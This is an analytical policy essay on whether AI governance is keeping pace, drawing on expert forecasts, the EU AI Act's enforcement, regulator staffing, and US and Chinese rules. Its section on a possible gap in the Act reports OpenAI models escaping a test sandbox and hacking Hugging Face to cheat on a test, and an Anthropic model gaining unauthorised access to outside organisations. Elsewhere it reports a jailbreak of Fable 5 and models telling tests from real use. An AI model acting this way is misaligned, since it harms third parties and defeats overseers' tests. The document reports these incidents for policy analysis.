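With about four years left, states have made little progress towards robust global governance. The Council of Europe's convention still lacks the ratifications it needs, and it has no provisions aimed at general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) therefore does not count the convention as creating new obligations on such models for the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed it. In 2025, UN members agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI, but SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found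 that many of that year's talks on AI and international security remained exploratory.

The evidence on the AI Office is mixed. It now has its enforcement powers and has begun to send companies formal requests, and the panel's five years run until 2029. But in 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would simplify and loosen the EU's digital laws. Ojanen and colleagues warn that it could take away some of the tools authorities need to keep the AI Act effective. Experts said in 2024 that the Act's future depended on the institutions behind it, and they were right to see this as a key uncertainty.

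Only three of the 22 experts had thought severe restrictions on large models likely, and in their article Ojanen and colleagues counted the absence of such restrictions as something the panel had got right. That forecast is now harder to assess, because in June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's most capable models.

### A dated forecast and an early test

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Some of the panel's experts work on AI policy, but others are economists or come from other fields, so these are not purely the views of policy specialists.

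Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also noted that in August 2026 the EU would gain the power to restrict models. Those who expected a later date argued that governments had less need to act while companies held models back themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom regulate its release.

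Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 for everyone, three days after its public release, because the company could not tell citizens from non-citizens. The reported cause of the ban was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for weaknesses in software. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners before a wider release. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 at the end of June.

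The directive did not settle the LEAP question, because it came after the models' release. The GPT-5.6 case comes closer because the government delayed a general release, but it did so by request, not by order. Both camps can claim some support. The government acted much sooner than the median forecast might suggest, but when it issued an order, the model was already on the market, which the sceptics had said was normal.

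A government can also act quickly in an emergency without keeping pace with AI. The government moved within three days of the release, but neither company knew in advance what process applied. Anthropic asked for shared standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, President Trump had signed an order the week before Fable 5's release asking companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release, and had divided responsibility for testing them among several security agencies. It is therefore consistent to believe both that a major government will probably block a release by 2034 and that institutions will not have kept pace by 2035.

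### What the panels asked, and what they left out

The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, put broader questions to 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. About half were US citizens. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% expected AI to match or exceed human abilities at any task by 2036. Over the same period, 71% expected the United Nations to lose influence and only 6% expected it to gain any. So at least 29% must have expected both human-level AI and a weaker UN.

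When asked where international cooperation would grow most over the decade, 20% of respondents chose technology governance, slightly more than chose climate change. This is only weak evidence of optimism about AI governance, because technology governance covers much more than AI and respondents had to choose an area even if they expected very little growth in any of them. Technology governance also ranked above climate change only after the share choosing climate change fell from 49% two years earlier.

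IFLScience reports that 73% of respondents in the same survey expected AI to make lethal decisions on the battlefield without a human involved. States have long discussed limits on such weapons. According to SIPRI, the mandate of the government expert group leading one set of talks ends in 2026, when states must decide whether to start negotiating a new instrument. The survey result is a forecast about use, so it is consistent with states either failing to agree on rules or adopting rules that permit the practice.

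In a three-round Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2025, experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk up to 2030 under two scenarios, according to MIT Sloan, the institute's business school. In one, governments and organisations carry on as they are, and in the other they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how much the experts think such efforts would help, but not whether they expect anyone to make them.

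The panels' results can look like repeated measurements of the same pessimism, but they measured different judgements:

| Source | What experts judged | By when | Result | Type of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Segal | Coherence of international governance | 2035 | Median 29 out of 100 | Adoption and enforcement combined |
| Brandt and Segal | Whether domestic institutions will have kept pace | 2035 | 5% said yes | Speed and capacity |
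| Ojanen and colleagues | Robust instruments of global governance | 2030 | 28% thought it likely | Mainly adoption |
| Ojanen and colleagues | A powerful, well-resourced AI Office | 2029 | Average 3.23 out of 5 | Enforcement |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Whether the AI Act's approach will last | No date | 7 of 21 thought it likely | Effect |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A major government restricts an AI release | 2030 | Median 50% | Use of a power, once |
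| Aylward and colleagues | Area where cooperation will grow most | 2036 | 20% chose technology governance | Direction of change |

The large surveys of 2025 and 2026 provide the strongest evidence on whether states will agree and whether institutions will act fast enough, and experts are clearly pessimistic about both. Only the European panel was asked separately whether a particular regulator would become strong and whether a particular law would last. Its 22 members were undecided on both questions, and they answered before the regulator had used any of its powers.

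## Which tools do experts expect to work?

American security practitioners expect model testing to do the most to prevent a catastrophe and international coordination to do the least. The European specialists in the Policy Delphi gave top priority to funding and staffing enforcement, and most rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

### Testing first, international coordination last

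Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked security practitioners to rate several approaches to catastrophic AI risk from 1 ("not effective") to 5 ("highly effective"). Model testing and evaluation received a 4 or 5 from 79% of respondents, technical safeguards from 74%, operational governance from 71% and international coordination from 44%.

The detailed results give lower figures than the summary, 74% for testing and 69% for technical safeguards, without explaining the difference. The summary may leave out people who answered "unsure". If about 6% were unsure about testing, 74% of all respondents would be 79% of those with an opinion. The 79% is better to compare with the 44% because both come from the summary, but testing ranks first in both sets of results.

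Practitioners disagreed most about how effective international coordination would be, with a meaningful share choosing each point on the scale. Some may have given it a low score because they doubted that states would coordinate at all, rather than because they thought coordination would be ineffective.

Testing a model reduces risk only if someone competent runs the tests and someone with authority acts on a bad result. Some practitioners doubted that the US government could do either. In their written answers, they described a government that has "no independent capacity for evaluation" and must rely on what companies tell it. They also saw no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign.

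Experts already supported testing in spring 2023, when Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. The survey listed 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, and on average the experts agreed with all of them. Ninety-eight percent agreed that the companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and hire people to attack their models in search of flaws.

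The experts could support every item on the list without having to choose between them, so their answers are weak evidence of which practices they expected to work best. The security survey is more useful here because its respondents rated effectiveness, and they rated some approaches much lower than others.

### Why practitioners want arms control anyway

Only 44% of the practitioners rated international coordination as effective, but 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Ten percent opposed this and 17% were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "Other" gave conditional support. Some of them doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms to come first.

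At least roughly one in six respondents must have supported arms control without rating international coordination as effective. Someone who gives an agreement a one-in-four chance of working may still reasonably want the government to try, because the effort of negotiating is small compared with the harm of a war. The two questions also covered different subjects. States have long experience of agreements on particular weapons, while "international coordination" on catastrophic AI risk could mean many different things.

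The 42 practitioners who answered a separate set of questions on nuclear weapons preferred specific measures. Asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, 72% chose confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how each side uses AI in nuclear command and control. Bans on particular uses were chosen by 62%, and 59% wanted to use AI to help check compliance with treaties. Only 26% chose relying on informal norms alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the survey, describes the experts as sceptical of norms and diplomacy but eager for confidence-building measures.

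The survey team invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, so people who already cared about AI policy were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. Respondents, however, differed in how cautious they were. When asked to weigh speed of development against safety, 32% leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top of a list.

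### Agreement on standards, but not on their form

Another 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered questions about AI and cyberattacks. Of these, 93% chose some kind of regulatory standard as the most effective approach, but they split over which:

| Most effective approach to AI cyber risks | Share |
|---|---|
| Federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector | 36% |
| Standards for each sector | 31% |
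| Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | 26% |

The announcement describes the 93% as favouring "mandatory regulations", but the survey report labels only the option that 26% chose as mandatory, and a sector standard could be voluntary. The result is good evidence that these experts want standards, but weak evidence that they support any particular bill. However, they had to pick a single approach, so many of them might accept another as second best.

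One respondent thought the most exposed targets were poorly funded operators of essential services, such as water and rural power. A single federal rule would cover these operators, but they might not be able to afford to comply. Sector-specific rules could take their budgets into account, but would leave gaps wherever a sector's regulator was slow or weak.

Eighty-five percent of the cyber experts also wanted oversight in place before AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, reached certain capabilities. But 92% thought today's agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own. If the question about oversight covered that ability, the oversight they wanted is already late.

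In the survey, 25 respondents were asked which single use of AI would do most to reduce the threat from biological and chemical weapons. Nine chose watching for new disease outbreaks, five chose screening orders for synthetic DNA, and five chose developing medical treatments faster. All three would help even against someone using a model that no regulator had tested. However, the respondents were choosing among uses of AI, so their answers do not show that they preferred these defences to regulation.

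### Enforcement before drafting

In the second round of their Policy Delphi, in May and June 2024, Ojanen and colleagues asked how important six things were for keeping the EU's AI rules effective as the technology changed. Eighteen experts answered on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Factor | Average | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities to enforce the rules | 4.44 | 84% |
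| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 3.94 | 78% |
| A definition of AI that is not tied to one technology | 3.61 | 61% |
| The risk-based approach | 3.61 | 61% |
| Setting standards with industry | 3.56 | 55% |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 3.39 | 50% |

The 84% represents 15 people, 12 of whom gave resources the highest score. The panel rated how legislators write the law as less important. One member thought a technology-neutral definition of AI might be "a red herring", and another pointed out that courts can already interpret laws flexibly. Sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, came last even though the EU increasingly uses them. Half the experts still considered them important.

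An expert can think that resources matter most because regulators seem unlikely to get them, so these scores do not show that the experts expected regulators to get the money.

### Rejecting self-regulation, but not standards

Eighty percent of the panel disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One expert argued that competition made self-regulation "wholly unsuitable", and said that AI companies had promised the British government early access to their models for testing but had not provided it.

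The statement defined self-regulation broadly, to include technical standards, codes of practice and conformity assessments, which are checks that a product meets the rules. Ten of the 18 experts still rated setting standards with industry as important, and at least six of those ten must also have rejected reliance on self-regulation. These views are compatible because the panel rejected making industry's own work the main basis of policy. A standard can specify exactly what a vague legal duty requires, while the regulator keeps the power to punish a company that ignores it.

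Only one person in this round worked in industry, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's make-up may have raised its confidence in formal regulation. A panel with more company lawyers and engineers might well have favoured self-regulation more, though companies also benefit from competent regulators who apply the law predictably.

The experts also rated how important different forums could be for global cooperation on AI. Standards bodies averaged 3.63 out of 5, international agreements 3.58, a new scientific body 3.42 and a network of AI safety institutes 3.37. Cooperation through the United Nations averaged 2.79. With 19 respondents, the differences among the first four are too small to matter, but the UN was clearly behind. Ojanen and colleagues link the UN's low score to doubts about its effectiveness and speed.

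A similar cause may explain part of the American practitioners' disagreement about international coordination. A respondent picturing engineers agreeing on a test method could reasonably score it higher than one picturing a vote in the UN General Assembly.

Some of the tools the panel liked most do not regulate AI models. To deal with the concentration of power in the AI industry, the experts supported public investment in digital infrastructure (average agreement of 4.42 out of 5) and stricter competition rules for dominant companies (4.32). They also leaned towards adapting existing laws for sectors such as health and transport before writing new ones specific to AI.

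### Where governance failure ranks among AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the MIT-led Delphi study, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. One of these, governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, was not among the five risks the experts judged most severe or the five they most often named as a top concern.

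Saeri and colleagues report experts' estimates of each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If governments and organisations carry on as they are, the experts put the chance at about 14% for governance failure, about 17% for competitive dynamics (the pressure to race) and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, the most severe risk.

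The 57% beside "governance failure" in the study's appendix is the share of the panel, 155 people, who claimed expertise in the subject, not a rating of the risk. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the 14% comes from this group. Its members may be more worried about governance than other experts are.

Governance failure may also matter more than its rank suggests. One expert called it "a direct cause of other harms", especially racing and unsafe releases. If a weak regulator lets a company release a model that helps someone build a weapon, an expert could count any resulting deaths under weapons, dangerous capabilities or governance failure. Because the categories overlap, the ranking cannot show how much harm better governance would prevent.

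In the study's second scenario, which assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 12%, down from 21.5% in the first scenario. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the one for governance failure fell to between 5% and 10%. On these estimates, even moderate measures would greatly reduce the risks, though none fell below 5%.

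The experts did not rate individual measures, and the description of the second scenario was brief, so each may have imagined a different package. It is therefore impossible to tell whether they were crediting tests, laws, company safeguards or some mixture. One expert suggested that AI developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum safety standards for the industry, but was less sure what would work internationally.

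Some risks seem to need tools other than testing. The estimate for concentration of power fell from 18% to 11%, and one expert doubted that technical measures alone could reverse such concentration, because the companies building AI are often best placed to benefit from it. A model that passes every safety test can still make its owner too powerful. The practitioners who ranked testing first were asked about catastrophic risk in general, and might have chosen differently if asked about concentration of power.

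### Could disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work?

Respondents in these surveys mostly rated broad categories, with little detail about who would do what. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four specific US proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that each faces technical limits (nobody may know how to do what the rule requires) and institutional limits (the responsible body may lack the skill, money or authority). They also warn that a rule can target the wrong harm, or serve one value at the expense of another.

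**Disclosure** requires a company to reveal facts about its system. A label telling users that they are talking to a machine is cheap to add and easy to check, but it doesn't stop the machine from helping with a cyberattack. More useful facts are harder to supply, since even the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything it can do. Someone also has to check what the company says. Supporters can reply that a company could report its test results to a regulator instead of the public, with penalties for false statements. This would avoid relying on notices nobody reads, but it would work only if the regulator had staff who could understand the results.

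**Registration** gives the government a list of AI systems or their developers. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. A broad definition of AI would cover huge numbers of ordinary programs, while a narrow one would miss systems that matter. Models also change after release, and anyone can modify a model that its developer has made freely available. The problem is smaller for frontier AI, because few companies build such systems and the law could require registration above a certain amount of computing power. But Ojanen and colleagues note that rules based on computing power could become obsolete as models grow more efficient. A register also reduces harm only if an authority uses it to decide whom to inspect.

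**Licensing** goes furthest, because a company would need permission before building or releasing a system. The authority would have to decide what counts as safe enough, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A medicines regulator can ask for trials against a named disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Licensing could also lead to regulatory capture and protect large companies from competition, since they can best afford the process and have the most influence over its criteria.

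Some members of the Delphi panel nevertheless recommended high standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration. The main argument for licensing is that a company would have to hold back a model while nobody understands its dangers, rather than release it and leave the public to carry the risk. Applying the requirement only to the largest developers would also spare small companies most of the burden. These are good replies to the worry about competition, but the authority would still need a way to recognise a safe model.

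In **auditing**, an outsider checks a system or a company against set criteria. These criteria are often missing or disputed, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Values such as fairness and privacy can also conflict. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups unequally, an auditor may need data on people's ethnicity, which privacy rules discourage companies from collecting.

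Financial auditing had a similar problem with independence. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a public board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. A government could create a similar board for AI auditors, or pay the auditors itself. Either step would make audits more honest but might not make them more informative, because accountants have detailed rules for what a company's books should contain, and AI auditors have no comparable rules for what makes a general-purpose model safe.

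Supporters can also argue that Guha and colleagues' objections are strongest when each tool is used alone. A regulator can use a register to decide which companies to watch, an auditor can use disclosures to decide what to examine, and a company that could lose its licence has a reason to fix what the auditor finds. Combining the tools would overcome several of their separate weaknesses, but if nobody can reliably measure a danger, companies still cannot accurately disclose it, auditors cannot check for it, and licensing authorities cannot know whether to refuse a licence because of it.

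## Can lawmakers and regulators keep up with AI?

Lawmakers can write rules for AI in under a year, as California and China have shown, but the EU took more than five years to go from a proposed law to enforceable duties on the most capable models. Its regulator now has strong powers over AI companies but few specialists, and public authorities often depend on the companies to tell them when something has gone wrong.

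### The sceptics' argument

The sceptics' argument combines two ideas that are older than today's AI. In the early 1980s David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. In 2009 Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and business, attributed the pacing problem to law changing slowly and in small steps. Ojanen and colleagues apply both ideas to the AI Act and see a conflict between information and time.

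A law does the most good if it passes after lawmakers know enough to target it well and before the technology is too entrenched to change. Passing a law usually takes years. If AI becomes entrenched faster than that, lawmakers who wait for evidence will finish too late, and those who start early will have to guess what the danger will be. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed.

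Testing would ease the dilemma if it let regulators find a model's dangers before release instead of waiting for the harm. But Bengio and colleagues report that it is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until the model is on the market.

The argument has two weak points. It assumes that lawmaking is always slow, but some governments legislate much faster than others. It also assumes that a law has to describe the technology it covers, because a new product would not make any other kind of law out of date.

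### Sixty-three months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, just over 63 months later. AI changed a great deal in that time:

| Months since the proposal | The EU's law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (April 2021) | The Commission proposes the Act | OpenAI's GPT-3 is less than a year old |
| 19 (December 2022) | National governments settle their negotiating position | OpenAI has just released ChatGPT |
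| 31 (December 2023) | Governments and the European Parliament agree on the main terms | GPT-4 has been available for nearly nine months |
| 39 (August 2024) | The Act enters into force | OpenAI releases o1, which reasons at length before it answers, six weeks later |
| 51 (August 2025) | Duties on general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 the same week |
| 63 (August 2026) | The Commission can enforce those duties | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are about two months old |

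The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and had no separate rules for models that people could use for almost anything. Legislators worked out most of the rules for such models in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Sceptics can fairly say that the draft missed the most important development in the field, but defenders can answer that the long procedure gave legislators time to correct a mistake that a law passed in 2022 would have contained.

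Slow drafting explains only part of the 63 months. The EU took nearly 38 months to adopt the Act, and the other 25 or so, about 40%, were a waiting period that legislators wrote into the law. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that companies already had duties in the last year of that period, but the Commission could not investigate them or impose fines. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the AI Office "very cooperative" during that year. The EU could have saved a full year by starting the Commission's enforcement powers on the same day as the companies' duties, but it would then have had to enforce the rules with a smaller and less prepared AI Office.

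### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, moved several dates and added new bans:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
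| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | Not in the Act | December 2026 |

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a smaller concession, which gives providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to label AI-generated content. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not change frontier developers' duties, because it concerns high-risk systems and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models come from separate articles of the Act.

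The rules for general-purpose models, the newest technology, are already enforceable, although the Commission had not proposed them in 2021. The high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 proposal, will now start more than 79 months after it. They are late partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready, and partly because politicians feared for European competitiveness.

The Omnibus became law in less than nine months. The EU can evidently change AI law quickly when governments and the Parliament agree. Here they mostly wanted to give companies more time, but they also used the law to ban a harmful type of product.

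### An incident that may fall outside the Act

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026, days before the new powers began. To cheat on the test they were taking, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

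The EU AI Act may not cover the models' escape. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, who describe the breach as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The argument for applying it is that providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of losing control of them. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists this risk among the large-scale harms the rules cover. Whether the Act applies may depend largely on whether the models were already on the market when they escaped.

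This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. An AI agent with access to a computer can attack another company before the agent is released. When legislators negotiated the Act, it was reasonable to assume that a product could hardly harm outsiders before its release. Few people would have written a rule for such attacks in 2021, and closing the gap now may need another amendment.

The Commission has tried to use its powers. In October it disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents at the two labs, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the first test of enforcement. In the Anthropic incident, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Office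 had first read the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

On 6 December, more than four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. This pace is slow for AI, with new frontier models arriving every few months, but quick by the standards of EU enforcement against technology companies. The Commission's competition case over Google's shopping service took almost seven years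 from opening to fine.

### Can a law outlast the technology?

Supporters of regulation reply that a good law does not have to match every product, because legislators can write it in technology-neutral terms that govern what a system does to people rather than how it works. A ban on sex discrimination in hiring applies equally to a manager, a scoring program and a chatbot, and no advance in AI makes it obsolete. The academic on the Delphi panel who said that regulation sets values for new technologies to meet made much the same point.

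Neutral wording protects a law only against changes that lawmakers can imagine. The 2021 draft of the AI Act did not favour any particular AI technique, but it assumed that every system had an intended purpose, and general-purpose models did not fit that assumption. Neutral wording works best for familiar harms such as discrimination and fraud. A rule about a new danger, such as a model's ability to break into computers, needs a way to measure that danger, and the measurement can go out of date even if the principle does not.

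Legislators can also let regulators update the details. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change certain thresholds and lists through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object within a few months. For example, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less, the Commission can lower that threshold without a new law. It cannot remove the exemption for testing before release this way, because the legislature did not delegate that question. Ojanen and colleagues also mention sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. These force a review, but they also give opponents a regular chance to let the law lapse.

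Older laws can sometimes cover harm from AI. Liability law, which makes whoever causes damage pay for it, doesn't require anyone to foresee the damage. The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, and the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. But Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, complains that the EU has neglected liability for AI, and Uuk reports that other members want to add liability provisions to the Act. Liability also works badly for the largest risks, because a company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage, and knowing this may make the company less careful.

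The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is testing how far an old law applies to AI. Its founding law, as amended in 1938, lets it act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

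None of this required Congress to pass an AI law, which counts against the claim that law always arrives too late. But the FTC looks at whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, and a company that describes a dangerous model honestly may not have deceived anyone. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it often has to reach a settlement first and can fine the company only if it breaks the terms. The investigation is good evidence that an existing agency can get information from AI companies, but it does not yet show that the agency can make the models safer.

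### The staff behind the powers

The expertise of the regulator's staff matters most in regulating AI. Few legislators understand pharmacology, but they regulate medicines by giving the task to an agency with scientists. Legislators are often criticised for not understanding technology, and Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recalls a US senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money if it was free. Rusbridger also argues that before the 2008 financial crisis, nearly all the people who understood complex derivatives worked for the firms selling them. The derivatives example is more worrying than the senator's embarrassing question because the regulators lacked the expertise too.

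The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June. Seven months later, Voss (2024) counted around 85 staff in *Getting serious about AI rules*, only 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. The total passed 140 only in 2026, when Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that just over 40 staff worked in the AI safety unit. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models.

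The Office's total headcount overstates the number of enforcers, because the Office also promotes AI and represents the Commission in international talks. Politis puts the two units responsible for enforcement at 71 people. If the twelve companies that published safety frameworks in 2025 roughly indicate how many developers need close attention, the safety unit has between three and four people for each. A team that small can read a company's documents and ask good questions, but it would struggle to repeat the company's tests on every new model.

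The European Commission's AI Office should gain more enforcement staff in 2027. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for AI safety and security specialists, lawyers, paralegals and project managers. The first contract lasts a year, with extensions possible up to six. Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages, which rules out many of the world's AI safety researchers. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission can postpone or stop the recruitment.

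A study by the think tank Pour Demain comes closest to measuring what the Office needs. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain judged the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills every new post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, some of whom work on other parts of the Act. Pour Demain's estimate is informed but not impartial, since it also campaigns for strict enforcement and was one of the groups behind the open letter to EU leaders. An independent audit would be more useful if it measured results as well as headcount, such as how many company claims the Office has checked itself.

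The time it takes to fill important posts is another measure of capacity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* noted in 2025 that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after that deadline. The Commission also now has an advisory panel of 60 independent scientists, which had just held its first meeting when enforcement began.

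National governments are further behind. The Act relies on them to enforce most of the high-risk rules, and each had to name a single contact point by August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Naming a contact point is much easier than hiring inspectors. The Omnibus has given governments more time before the high-risk rules apply, and this record suggests some of them needed it.

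### Expertise without power, and power without expertise

Unlike the EU, the United Kingdom began by building technical expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but no law obliges a company to give it access. Transformer compared the institute's £100 million in funding with €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office. These early budgets are a poor guide to present spending, but they show how differently the two governments started. The British institute may be better at finding dangerous capabilities, but it is less well placed than the AI Office to act on them.

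The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements. The US government can act forcefully without the center, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the security practitioners who said the government had no independent capacity to evaluate models identified a real weakness.

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is the clearest counterexample to the pacing problem. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put the final version into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had been registered. The regulator could move quickly because, unlike the EU, it did not need the agreement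 of an elected parliament or 27 governments. Much of its attention goes to political content, so a high rate of registration does not show that it can find or control dangerous capabilities. The Chinese rules also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which leaves a gap similar to the one in the EU's rules.

The main public bodies differ more in their powers than in their speed:

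| Body | What it can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Information, access to models, corrective measures and fines | Few specialists, and uncertain reach over unreleased models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; companies give it access by agreement | A company can refuse |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing; companies take part by agreement | It cannot act on a bad result |
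| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony about unfair or deceptive practices | It has no general power over AI safety |
| California's attorney general | Penalties, through the courts, for breaking the state's frontier AI law | The law's main duties cover only the largest developers |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment and registration of many public services | The generative AI rules exempt systems not offered to the public |

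### American states move first

The United States has no general federal law on AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for federal rules that would override state laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies and help China. Quartz reports that the states largely ignored it. California's governor ordered AI companies with state contracts to follow safety and privacy standards, and New York passed a bill requiring companies to report safety incidents. In May, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026) argued that Washington lacked both a strong plan and a sense of urgency. Its two authors come from different parties and each advised a different president on AI, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan.

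California's frontier AI law, SB 53, shows how fast a state can act. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

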